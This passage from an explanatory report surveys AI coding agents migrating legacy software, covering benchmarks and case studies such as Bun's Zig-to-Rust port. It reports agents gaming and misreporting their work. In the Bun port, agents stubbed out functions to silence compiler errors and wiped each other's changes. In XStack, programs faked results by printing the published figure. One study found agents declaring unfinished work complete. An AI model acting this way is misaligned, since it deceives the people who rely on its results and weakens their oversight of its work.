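Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with five accepted migrations out of 20 and an average score of 47.0 out of 100 at its second-highest effort setting, which cost about $75 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol was second with 28.5 and Kimi K3 third with 19.5. Three of the eight models had no accepted migrations at any setting.

### Which migrations were hardest

Changing the build toolchain was easiest and changing the language was hardest. In this table, the percentage for each of the last two stages is based only on attempts that passed the previous stage.

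| Type of migration | Passed audit | Passed all fixed checks | Survived opposing agents | Accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build toolchain | 80.8% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 6 of 78 | 31.4 |
| Platform | 57.7% | 37.8% | 23.5% | 4 of 78 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 72.5% | 18.9% | 56.0% | 14 of 182 | 12.0 |
| Language | 54.9% | 12.0% | 33.3% | 4 of 182 | 5.6 |

When agents change the build tools or the platform, most of the program's own code can stay the same, so the program tends to pass the fixed checks. The opposing agents then find differences in less obvious places. When agents change the language or framework, they have to rewrite the code, and the fixed checks catch most of the mistakes first.

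A few tasks account for most of the successes. All six accepted toolchain migrations came from one project, as did all four platform migrations. Nine of the 14 accepted framework migrations were of the 803-line upload server, the smallest program in the benchmark. Three of the four accepted language migrations were from JavaScript to TypeScript, which is JavaScript with added type information. On the other six language tasks, agents produced one accepted migration in 156 attempts. A move from COBOL to Java is more like those six tasks than like a move from JavaScript to TypeScript.

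### Does the audit reject the right programs?

To check the audit, two software engineering researchers who had not worked on the benchmark independently judged 156 of the attempts, using the same questions as the model. They agreed with it 89.7% of the time. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model had rejected a migration that the human accepted. Twelve of those 14 would have scored zero anyway because they failed fixed checks, so at most two attempts in this sample scored zero only because the audit was stricter than the human. Each researcher judged different tasks, so the results do not show how often two people would agree.

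The GPT model that runs the audit was also one of the eight competitors. It passed 57.1% of the attempts by GPT models and 72.5% of the others, so there is no sign of bias towards GPT models.

It is harder to judge whether the audit uses the right criteria. One task was to move cmark, a 22,619-line text-formatting program, from C to Rust. Five attempts passed all 4,184 fixed checks and seven of the eight audit questions. All five failed the remaining one, whether the program was really implemented in Rust, because they had translated the C line by line. Rust can prevent many memory errors that C allows, but these versions gained little of that protection because they kept the C program's manual memory handling.

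Such a translation is a port, like the one at American Express, and many people would call it a successful migration. An employer that only wants to get payroll off the mainframe might be satisfied with a line-by-line translation, but one that chose Rust for its safety would have good reason to reject it. The human reviewers can't settle whether it should count as a migration, since they applied the same rule. But at least five of the 30 attempts that "preserved behaviour without migrating" did replace the old language.

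### What a score of zero leaves out

The all-or-nothing rule for fixed checks makes sense if the new program has to replace the old one without review, because other software may depend on any of the behaviours checked. In most real projects, though, somebody would review it first. On PyCryptodome, a set of encryption tools for Python, five models passed 380 of 381 checks and failed the same one because their packages had an empty description, which would have left the project's public download page blank. An engineer could probably fix that in minutes, yet the models got the same score as if they had handed back the original program.

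Hong and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 5, at its best setting, passed an average of 92.8% of checks. That figure can overstate progress, because an untouched copy would get 100%. The zero result shows that the agent did not finish alone, but neither number measures how much work remains.

Each configuration attempted each task only once, so luck also affects the scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 47.0 at its second-highest effort setting but only 31.0 at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at its three highest settings, in rising order of effort, were 19.0, 9.5 and 28.5. These swings could easily be chance, though more effort may sometimes hurt. If the 20 tasks were a random sample of similar migrations, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 10% to 50%.

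### What it means when six agents find nothing

An accepted migration can still be incorrect, even though six hours of searching found no difference in behavior. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) notes that no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so a verdict of "equivalent" means only that the evidence supports equivalence within a stated scope and budget.

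The result also depends heavily on which agents do the searching. Two of the six opposing agents used Claude Opus 5, and they refuted 55.7% and 53.4% of the 88 programs that reached them. The other four used weaker models and refuted between 21.6% and 26.1%. Without the two strongest agents, the benchmark would have accepted 46 migrations instead of 28. If Hong and colleagues replace the opposing agents with newer models, the same program could score lower next year, and scores from different years will not be comparable.

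Requiring an executable test guards against agents that approve or reject work too readily. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a small study by developers of a tool for experiments on agents, researchers took finished code, removed one condition the code was supposed to check, and asked agents to verify the work. When the code had been moved to new files, agents restored the condition in all 36 sessions. When the code was a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions and often declared the work complete. The study grew out of a real case in which a migration was reported finished although old code remained.

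A mathematical proof would cover every possible input. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, asked agents to write faster versions of 189 functions, along with computer-checked proofs that the results never changed. The agents succeeded for 156. However, the old and new versions were both in Lean, a language designed for such proofs. The researchers had first translated 17 applications into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust, and they had to rely on differential tests to check those translations. For now, proofs are more useful for improving a program after a migration than for checking the migration itself.

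### A more tolerant benchmark, and newer models

*XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the untouched copy by changing the hardware. Agents had to move 20 machine-learning projects from PyTorch, a framework mostly used on Nvidia's chips, to JAX on Google's chips. The new program may not run PyTorch, so an untouched copy fails. The new version must train a model that reaches the original's result within a set tolerance, but it does not have to match every output.

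Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 15 of the 20 projects, including three in a second phase, in which the researchers told the agent which experiment they were grading. Without those three, its success rate was 60%, far above the 25% of migrations accepted in SWE Refactor Bench. The tolerance is probably part of the reason, but the tasks are also very different.

Reaching the target number was weak evidence on its own. Across seven agents, 102 results reached it, and two model judges rejected 56 of them. One program wrote the published result into its output next to its own result, and another tested its model on the data it had trained on. Of the rejected programs, 21 had broken a rule that let agents change only one file in the second phase, so not every rejected program had faked a result.

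Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra do not appear to have published scores on SWE Refactor Bench. They do have scores on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a benchmark with a similar safeguard that was released in November. Its 100 tasks require changes to large, unfamiliar programs, and Pigott checked that an untouched program and a change with no effect both score zero. Almost half of the tasks come with deliberately lazy or deceptive solutions, which the grading software has to classify correctly before release. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit for unfinished work. These tasks are change requests rather than migrations, so the scores are only weak evidence of how often the same models would complete a migration without breaking anything.

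## What happened when AI agents rewrote Bun?

AI agents rewrote Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The Rust version passed all of Bun's existing tests, but the team took another 14 weeks to release it, and it had bugs that the tests had missed. Anthropic owns Bun and made the model that did the work, so it has a commercial interest in the project appearing successful. Most of the figures come from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, a connection he discloses in his first lines.

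Sumner calls the project a rewrite, but the agents kept the old structure and translated it file by file, which makes it a port.

### Why Sumner wanted to leave Zig

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also downloads the packages that programs depend on, runs tests, and bundles source files for websites. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's agent Claude Code runs on it.

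JavaScript frees memory automatically once a program no longer needs it. Zig programmers have to free it themselves, and Bun's code has to manage both kinds of memory. Bun can crash if the Zig code frees something too early, and its memory use keeps growing if the code fails to free what it no longer needs. One typical bug crashed Bun when a program reset a compression stream while Bun was still writing to it in the background.

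Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Rust also frees memory automatically when the code that owns it finishes. Sumner had considered a strict style guide for the Zig code instead, but it would work only if people followed it. He does not blame Zig, because few programs need to mix the two kinds of memory.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that porting it by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. He says the team would never have done that. He planned to spend a week finding out whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do the port. Heise's *AI Porting* reports that on 5 May, two days into the work, he told critics he would very probably throw all the code away.

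Bun's tests were a big advantage because they are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the team could run them on both the Zig and Rust versions.

### Planning and writing the code

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide, which Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes as about 600 lines long. Among other rules, the guide banned Rust's standard tools for files and networking, because Bun has its own. It also required agents to leave a note wherever they had to rearrange code to satisfy the compiler.

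Rust programmers often have to specify a piece of data's lifetime, meaning how long it stays in use. The Zig code did not record lifetimes, so agents traced every field of every data structure through the code and proposed lifetimes for the difficult fields. Two more agents reviewed each proposal, and the results went into a table for all later agents to consult. Sumner read the table and the guide himself.

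He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. Later stages used much the same arrangement. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

Sumner describes a bug that a reviewing agent caught before the merge. Another agent's code called an outside library to close a data pipe, then immediately freed the pipe's memory. Because the library finishes closing pipes a moment later, it would have used the freed memory and then freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible.

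About two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing each other's work, a problem that a trial on three files could not have revealed because it only arose when many agents worked at once. They shared one copy of the project and used Git, a tool for recording changes to code. Some of their Git commands set aside or erased every unsaved change, including other agents' changes. Sumner banned all Git commands except those that saved a specific file. He did not have enough disk space to give each agent its own copy of the project, so he then split the agents between four copies, with 16 in each.

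At peak, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. "Absolutely none of it worked yet," Sumner writes.

### From 16,000 errors to a passing test suite

Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 parts to make it compile faster, but some of the parts depended on each other in circles, which Rust does not allow. He had agents work out where the code causing this belonged and move it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which a script divided among the agents. The agents worked through the errors from midnight until 11:30 am, Gergely writes, while Sumner and his team got some sleep.

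Some agents made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but do not do the original function's job. Others left workarounds and justified them in long comments. Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the agents had stopped producing stubs and long comments.

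Once the program compiled, it crashed as soon as it started. Agents fixed Bun's commands one by one until they could run the tests. Some of the tests deliberately write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner limited how much memory and processing power the tests could use, but the machine still crashed several times.

When the team first ran the full suite on its test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was down to 23, a drop of nearly 98%. As in the payroll example with 1,000 failing tests, the last few took almost as long as all the others, needing another day and a half to pass on Linux. Windows took longest.

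Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself, and merged the Rust code into the main version of Bun on 14 May. The agents had written the code, but Sumner, who knew Bun best, had spent most of the 11 days reading their output and adjusting their instructions.

### What it cost

| | |
|---|---|
| Start to merge | 11 days |
| Original Zig code | 535,496 lines |
| Agents at peak | about 64 |
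| Saved sets of changes | 6,778 |
| Tests on Linux | 60,624 |
| Individual checks in those tests | 1,386,826 |
| Cost at API prices | about $165,000 |

The API price is what an outside customer would have paid to use the model, and it comes to about 31 cents per line of Zig. Gergely points out that Anthropic's own cost was lower, and compares the price to a year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier American company. At that salary, the three engineers in Sumner's estimate would have cost about half a million dollars in salary alone. But nobody tested the estimate, and Sumner made it after the agents had succeeded.

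The $165,000 also understates the full cost because it covers only the model's work before the merge. It leaves out Sumner's time and the team's work between the merge and the release. Lockwood (2026) notes in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that it does not seem to include the test servers either, which appeared to have been running constantly since the merge.

Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the process if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, a test suite they can trust, and money to spend on a model without knowing how well it will work.

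### Two porting mistakes

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, according to Sumner.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. This assertion also added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. In Zig, an assertion is an ordinary function, so the code inside it always runs. The agents translated it into a Rust assertion that the compiler removes from the released program, along with the code inside it. The released program therefore never added the file, and updates broke for some projects that used the React framework. The debugging version kept the assertion and worked correctly.

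The other mistake was a temporary value that nobody replaced. Bun keeps a list of long file names, which spills over into extra blocks of memory when it gets full. Each block had room for 2,048 names in the Zig version, but an agent set this to 64 in the Rust version, with a comment saying that a later phase should change it. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. At that point, an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code made Bun try to use a slot just past the end of a list. Rust checks for this and stopped the program. The Zig version had no such check on Mac and Linux, so it would have written over other memory, but only in a project with millions of file names.

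Both mistakes got past the compiler, the reviewing agents and more than a million checks. The temporary value is more worrying because it was labelled as wrong in its own comment. It also shows that faithfully copying an old bug can be harmful if something else in the new version makes the bug easier to trigger.

### Fourteen weeks to a stable release

Sumner says that when he merged the code he was confident enough to commit to Rust but not to release the Rust version. Anthropic started using it before most of Bun's users did, and new versions of Claude Code ran on it from 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code in July and found a Bun version number the team had not yet released.

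The company Prisma also ran the Rust version before its stable release, in a service that hosts customers' programs. With Bun 1.3, Prisma had found memory leaks and database connections that did not recover after a virtual machine was paused and restarted. It tested the Rust version for the same failures and found none. This is better evidence than Claude Code's experience, because Prisma doesn't belong to Anthropic and was looking for specific faults.

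Everyone else waited from 12 May, when the last stable Zig version came out, until 20 August for the first stable Rust version, the longest gap between releases since 2022. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the dates the team announced and missed. On 24 June, Sumner promised a release on 7 July, and on 17 August he promised it for the next day.

Work besides the port also contributed to the wait. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) describes many new features and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. It also reports more than 2,900 fixed issues, but that total goes back to version 1.3.0, long before the port.

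Reviewing the agents' later work may also have slowed the project. Lockwood counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen writes that by mid-August the project had over 5,000 open proposals in total, compared with 441 for React. At Bloomberg, too, agents helped produce changes faster than people could accept them.

The tests passed after 11 days, and getting from there to a stable release took about nine times as long. The whole rewrite took under four months, while Sumner estimated that a team working by hand would need a year. Users could try preview versions before the stable release.

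### Bugs since August

Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.1*, lists 202 fixed issues and labels 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example:

- Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less gave up too early.
- A command for deleting a folder and its contents failed, which affected Prisma's database software.
- On Macs, Bun could not find some addresses on private company networks.

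Sumner does not say which of the 15 regressions came from the port. Other work could have caused some of them, because version 1.4.0 also changed how Bun manages memory and handles streams of data. One regression made Bun fail when it converted a list that contained itself into text. The JavaScript engine, which is in C++ and was not part of the port, normally does this conversion. The port therefore caused the 19 regressions the team knew of in July and between zero and 15 of those they fixed in September.

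The list also includes changes the team made on purpose. When a program connects securely to a website, Bun checks that the certificate matches the site's name. Older versions could take that name from a header the program set, which was unsafe if the header came from a user. Bun now takes the name from the web address. A program that relied on the old behaviour might stop working, but Sumner describes the change as a security improvement.

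In July, Sumner also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that Bun 1.4.0 would fix. A strict differential test against the Zig version would report many of these fixes as errors, so someone has to decide which differences to accept, as with the COBOL program that underpaid workers.

Version 1.4.2 came out a day after 1.4.1. *Bun v1.4.2* (Dylan, 2026) describes fixes for two regressions that 1.4.1 introduced, one of which stopped some programs built with the Elysia web framework from loading. These bugs came from changes made after the port, so they are not evidence against it.

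On 10 October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced 166 more fixes and a second port, of a program that checks TypeScript code for errors. The new checker passes all 51,210 of the original's official tests. The team thought these tests were not enough for such a complex program, so it also ran both checkers on 72 open-source projects it had deliberately misconfigured and required every error message to match in location and type. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* mentions no similar comparison between the original Bun and its port.

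### The critics

Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), is the best-known critic of the rewrite, which he discusses in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He also has a stake in the dispute, since Zig lost a famous user and the foundation behind it lost a $60,000 annual donation. He admits that he had not thought the technology could do this, but says of Sumner that "he did it". The Bun team does not appear to have replied to Kelley directly, though Sumner's original post covers some of his points.

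**Nobody had read the code in full.** Kelley objects that the team shipped a million lines of unreviewed code because it trusted the tests, although the same tests had failed to catch the bugs in the Zig version. He is right that the tests were not enough, since they also missed the regressions in the rewrite.

Besides running the tests, Sumner says he checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and compared much of the Rust with the Zig himself. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends this procedure as serious engineering. Still, Sumner cannot have read all the code. By July there were about 780,000 lines of Rust, and to read that many in 11 days he would have had to read 49 lines a minute around the clock. The reviewing agents were also Claude, so they may have had some of the same blind spots as the agents that wrote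 the code.

Since the merge, the team has run 11 rounds of security review with another Claude product. It has also tested the parts of Bun that read files by giving them 100 billion automatically generated inputs. This testing led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people then reviewed.

Heise reports complaints that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out edits. Some edits could be legitimate. For example, one test expected Bun to give an error on a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the Zig version ran out of a certain kind of memory. The Rust version needed less of that memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test even though its behavior had improved. It is hard to know how many edits were legitimate without a list of them and the reasons for each.

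**Unsafe code.** Rust programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe", which lets it do things the compiler cannot check. Sumner says about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks. Most of the blocks are a single line that deals with C or C++ code, which Bun will keep using. Piirainen argues that with so many unsafe blocks, the port did not deliver the memory safety it promised.

The 4% figure probably understates the risk, because a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses. But the compiler now checks the other 96%, and at least some memory problems have improved. After Sumner bundled the same project 2,000 times in a row, the last Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. Sumner also plans to reduce the unsafe code over time. The audit in SWE Refactor Bench rejected similar translations from C and might have rejected this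 one too.

**Whether Bun needed Rust.** Kelley argues that teams get rid of bugs mainly by putting in the time to find them, and that Bun's team had not done so. Sumner says the team tested the Zig version with random inputs around the clock, but Kelley says the team told him on calls that it did no such testing. The two may be describing different periods.

Kelley also thinks Rust gets credit for improvements that were possible in Zig. Sumner reports that Bun became 2% to 5% faster and attributes this to a technique for optimising code across languages. Kelley says Zig has supported that technique for as long as Bun has existed. Sumner's account also shows that much of the reduction in the program's size came from separate work. Kelley asked how long the Rust version takes to compile, since the Zig compiler, which is about as big as Bun was, compiles in 16 seconds. Sumner's post doesn't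 include a compile time.

Piirainen suggests the team could have used the same AI effort to clean up the Zig code. That might have fixed many of the same bugs without a 14-week gap between releases, but new Zig code would still have lacked Rust's automatic checks. The team had tried to fix the bundling leak in Zig, and Sumner says it did not merge the result because it was harder to be confident the code was right. That attempt came before the port, so it doesn't show what 64 agents could have done with the Zig code in 11 days.

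## How do AI migrations go where tests and documentation are poor?

Without good tests, AI agents tend to leave out parts of the original system. Teams get better results when they first build tests by recording what the original system does. Migrations of tens of thousands of lines have succeeded this way, usually with engineers available to help the agents. Bun already had a large test suite that worked in both languages, but most legacy systems start with much less to test with.

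### One pass over a Visual Basic system

One fairly typical legacy system is a program that more than 200 clients use to manage shopping malls. It is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. In April 2026, the engineer who maintains the program had Claude Code move 12 of its features, about 36,000 lines in total, to the newer language C#. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* reports that the agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had the old source code, a template for the new program and written instructions. The agent made one attempt at each feature, without human feedback. The new version kept the old database, so there was no data to convert.

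The engineer checked the results by hand. He had listed 331 things the old code did (160 business rules and 171 database operations). He looked for each one in the new code, then ran both versions and compared what they stored. A second engineer judged the 160 rules separately and agreed with him on 93% of them.

The agent reproduced 70% of the 331 items, including 92% for simple features, 81% for medium ones and 47% for the two most complex. Six of the 100 failures were code that did the wrong thing. In the other 94, the agent had left something out, often a neighbouring function such as a report or a data import. For example, when someone saves a purchase request that needs approval, the old program emails the approvers and holds the request until they respond. The new version creates the request without emailing the approvers or waiting for their response.

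The agent found most of the rules grouped in the main logic files, but often missed those in the code behind the screens. For example, one small feature lists product brands, and the rule that hides invalid records exists only in the code that loads the list. The agent left that rule out, although it had access to the file.

The 12 migrations took 59 minutes in total and cost about $50. The agent spent just over five minutes on the largest feature, which has almost 12,000 lines. As in RepoMod-Bench, it may have failed partly because it stopped early. At that price, the engineer could have asked it to check its work several times against the list of 331 items, though somebody who knew the system would still have had to write the list. The 70% is best read as the result of a single unreviewed pass.

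### When modernising breaks working code

An AI can also damage code that already works. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on updating 100 PHP files to version 8.3 of the language. The files came from a 2014 version of WordPress, a program for running websites. The models saw one file at a time, gave one answer per file and could not run anything. The study graded the answers with 630 hidden checks based on WordPress's documentation and the original code. It also tested the unchanged files and the output of Rector, a tool that updates PHP using fixed rules.

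| | Files passing every check | Working files broken | Faulty files fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged originals | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Rector | 82 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 58 | 33 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 51 | 1 |

Most of the damage was unnecessary. Rector had found 511 outdated features in the files, but only 37 had to change for PHP 8.3. The models broke between 36% and 60% of the files that already worked and required no changes.

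Many of the broken files would not load. In one, Claude had declared a return type where PHP does not allow one. An agent that could run the file would probably have noticed this at once. But even after the researchers restored the original version of every file that failed PHP's syntax check, the best model reached only 69. Some of the remaining errors were subtle, such as returning the number 123 where the original returned the text "123".

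These models are old by late 2026, and an agent with tools would do better, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. Mahmud and colleagues also chose files with many outdated features, which gave the models more to change. Their comparison with unchanged code is still useful to an owner, because a small migration is sometimes best.

### Recording the original system and replaying it

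A team without tests can make some using the original system. The team runs the old program on a set of inputs and saves the results, along with whatever the program read from databases and other systems. It then runs the new program with the same inputs and saved data, and compares the results.

In the payroll example, the employer could run March's hours through the COBOL program and save each employee's gross pay, tax and net pay. If the Java version later gets someone's net pay wrong, the agent can compare its gross pay and tax with the saved values to find which step went wrong. If the test compared only net pay, the agent would have to search the whole calculation.

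*Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, published by the AI company Mistral in September 2026, describes how the company used this method for a European energy operator. The operator wanted to convert its simulator of underground reservoirs to C++ from Fortran 77, a 1970s version of the scientific language Fortran. The program had 40,000 lines and no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and comments in the code. Much of its data sat in memory that any part of the program could change. Fortran 77 also treats a misspelled variable name as a new variable instead of reporting an error.

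Mistral's agents made the Fortran code save its state at points chosen by the operator's engineers. The C++ tests then loaded the saved values and checked that the new code produced the same numbers. More than 100 agents also wrote the missing documentation, starting with routines that call no others and then moving on to the routines that call them.

It took Mistral three attempts to find a way of working:

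1. Each agent translated one routine on its own, over the course of a week. The result worked, but it was Fortran in C++ syntax, with the same shared memory and the same tangled control flow.
2. Separate agents planned, coded, tested and reviewed each module. The code was much better, but the agents got stuck on bugs and nobody was there to help.
3. An engineer ran coding, testing and reviewing agents one module at a time, and stepped in when they got stuck.

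Mistral sells this kind of work, so its description of the project as a success deserves some caution. Its account of two unsatisfactory attempts is more convincing, because a vendor has little reason to invent them. The first attempt might have satisfied an owner who only wanted a port. Sfiligoi (2026), at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, reports a similar experience with a physics program of roughly 60,000 lines. Moving the program from Fortran to C++ took a few months, but language-model tools were inadequate on their own.

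Mike Krieger, who co-leads the Anthropic Labs team, had less trouble with an internal tool that he moved from Python to TypeScript over a weekend, according to Anthropic (2026). The often-quoted figure of 165,000 lines is the size of the new TypeScript program, not the Python original. Krieger changed the program's structure, so this was a rewrite. Hundreds of agents did the work, and Krieger ran the whole migration three times. After each of the first two runs, he threw away the code and improved the rules.

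To check the result, Krieger had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and compared what happened. Agents fixed the differences until all seven tasks matched. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran them four nights in a row, fixing what broke each time. These tests found small problems that the seven tasks had missed, so some work remained after the weekend. The new version starts six times faster, and preparing it for release takes about two seconds per platform instead of eight minutes.

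This is also a vendor's account, and it describes an internal tool, where faults do less harm than in a payroll system. Krieger's colleagues can report a fault and wait for a fix, but an employee whose pay is wrong may miss a rent payment.

Anthropic advises teams to check that their tests pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken copy.

### Searching for branches that no test reaches

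A recording contains only what happened while the team was recording. If nobody in department 47 worked a short shift in March, the recording will not show that the department has a four-hour minimum. The team therefore also needs inputs that trigger the program's less common behavior.

The "Locksmith Loop", which Ferenczi and colleagues developed at American Express, searches for such inputs. The agent does not write the new program in this method. A rule-based tool translates the COBOL into Java, and the agent helps when the search gets stuck or the two programs disagree. The loop works as follows:

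1. Software replaces the databases, files and other programs that the COBOL relies on with stand-ins that return prepared answers. The Java version gets the same stand-ins.
2. Six search methods try different inputs and prepared answers, looking for branches that no earlier test has reached. They stop when two rounds in a row find nothing new.
3. An analysis tool reads the code to find out which condition is blocking the way to an unreached block.
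4. The agent proposes a way past the condition, such as forcing a file to return a particular value or calling the block directly. The system makes the same change to both programs.
5. The system runs both programs and compares which blocks they entered, what they exchanged with the stand-ins and in what order, and their final data. It keeps the change only if it reaches new branches and the two programs match.
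6. The search starts again from the newly opened code, and the loop ends once the system has tried every blocked section.

When the COBOL and Java programs produce different results, the agent can correct the translation tool instead of the Java code. The correction then applies wherever the same COBOL pattern occurs.

One search method tries every pair of values from different fields. Suppose ten fields affect how payroll treats an employee, and each has five possible values. The fields have almost 9.8 million possible combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values, and a single test covers 45 of them. A few dozen tests can therefore include every pair, such as department 47 with a shift under four hours.

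Other code is harder to reach. A payroll program might correct an earlier month's pay only if several steps have had particular results and the database then gives a certain return code. The agent can force that return code in both the COBOL and the Java, so that both run the correction and the system can compare them.

Ferenczi and colleagues tried the loop on three programs.

| Program | Lines | Branches reached |
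|---|---|---|
| Small open-source program | 430 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
| Larger open-source program | 924 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
| Internal American Express program | 4,114 | 397 of 432 (91.9%) |

By the end, the Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test, including all 166 for the internal program. The six search methods had reached 110 of that program's 142 blocks of code, and the agent's changes made 25 more reachable. The loop ran on the internal program without human help, but on the 924-line program a person had to step in because the agent did not apply what it had learned from one blocked section to a similar one.

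The forced tests are weaker evidence than ordinary ones. If the agent makes both programs jump into the block that corrects earlier pay, matching outputs show that the block does the same thing in both. They do not show that the Java program would enter the block for the right employees, because the test skipped the condition that decides this. The forced value might also never occur in real data.

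The comparison can miss some differences in how COBOL and Java round numbers, which would be a serious gap for payroll. Ferenczi and colleagues do not claim that passing the comparison is enough to approve a migration.

### Fixed rules around the model at Bloomberg

Bloomberg also relied on fixed rules for much of the work in its two migration campaigns in the first half of 2026. In both, ordinary software sorted the projects, gathered information about them and checked the results. As the models improved, Corchero and colleagues let them do more of the writing, but the software still did all the checking.

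One campaign moved C++ projects to a different build tool. The model only extracted information from the old build files, such as which libraries a project needed, and fixed templates wrote the new ones. The system then compiled each project and ran its tests before sending the change to the project's owners. The other campaign changed how Python programs were packaged. These projects varied so much that the model had to write the changes itself. Its automatic checks were limited, and owners often could not tell whether a change worked until they deployed it.

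| | C++ build tool | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the better checks in the C++ campaign. The C++ projects were also more alike, and a part-time engineer helped their owners review the changes, so the checks may not explain all of it.

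The acceptance rates understate how useful the work was. Of 51 Python projects that rejected a change, 34 later made the migration themselves, and 14 of those reused most of the AI's version. The team estimates that the accepted changes saved well over a thousand working days. But the campaigns changed only how programs are built and packaged, so these migrations were simpler than moving a payroll system to a new language.

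### What became of the plan for Social Security

The US Social Security Administration has more than 60 million lines of COBOL, almost 15,000 times as many as the largest program in the Locksmith tests. In March 2025, SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software* described a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, to move the agency's payment software to another language within months. DOGE apparently intended to use AI. According to heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund*, the agency had begun a five-year move away from COBOL in 2017 but stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic.

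The plan met opposition in Congress. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (2025) reports that Representative Gerald Connolly cited a whistleblower who said the agency would replace critical systems without adequate planning. In June 2025, Senators Warren and Wyden warned that rushing the work could lose data and disrupt benefits for nearly 70 million people.

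The Social Security Administration does not appear to have carried out the plan or formally cancelled it, but it now argues against the idea. In its 2027 budget request, *FY27 Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, the agency defends COBOL as reliable and says that a large port "would introduce enormous destabilization risks". Its 2026 technology spending plan lists no project to replace COBOL, although some of the broader categories could include such work.

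The agency defends keeping COBOL partly on the grounds that it handles money accurately, while Java can introduce rounding errors unless programmers are careful. This is a weak reason, since Java can also do exact decimal arithmetic. A stronger argument is that the agency would have to run both systems side by side for a long time, because some events happen only once a year. Writing the code faster with AI would not shorten that period. Replaying saved records from earlier years could replace some of the waiting, if the agency has kept everything the old system read at the time.

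The plan tells us little about what AI could do with 60 million lines, because there is no sign that anyone tried.

### Has a bank or agency switched over?

None of these accounts describes a bank or government agency finishing the switch to a core system migrated mainly by AI. American Express tested its method without customer data, Bloomberg changed build and packaging systems, and Social Security still uses COBOL. An organisation could have made such a switch without publishing it.

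Porting a program off a mainframe doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. The New York Times completed a switch from COBOL to Java using a rule-based translation tool, before today's language models existed. *COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered* (2018), which appears to describe the same project, reports that testing was the hardest part. The new system did the same job as the old one, but eight months after the switch its owners still had problems adding features, passing on knowledge of the business and recruiting engineers.

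Even vendors of coding agents do not expect the code to be the slowest part of a migration. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* tells customers that agents can finish the work in months, but that the pace depends on how quickly the organisation can manage the change.

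## Which causes of human failure carry over to AI agents?

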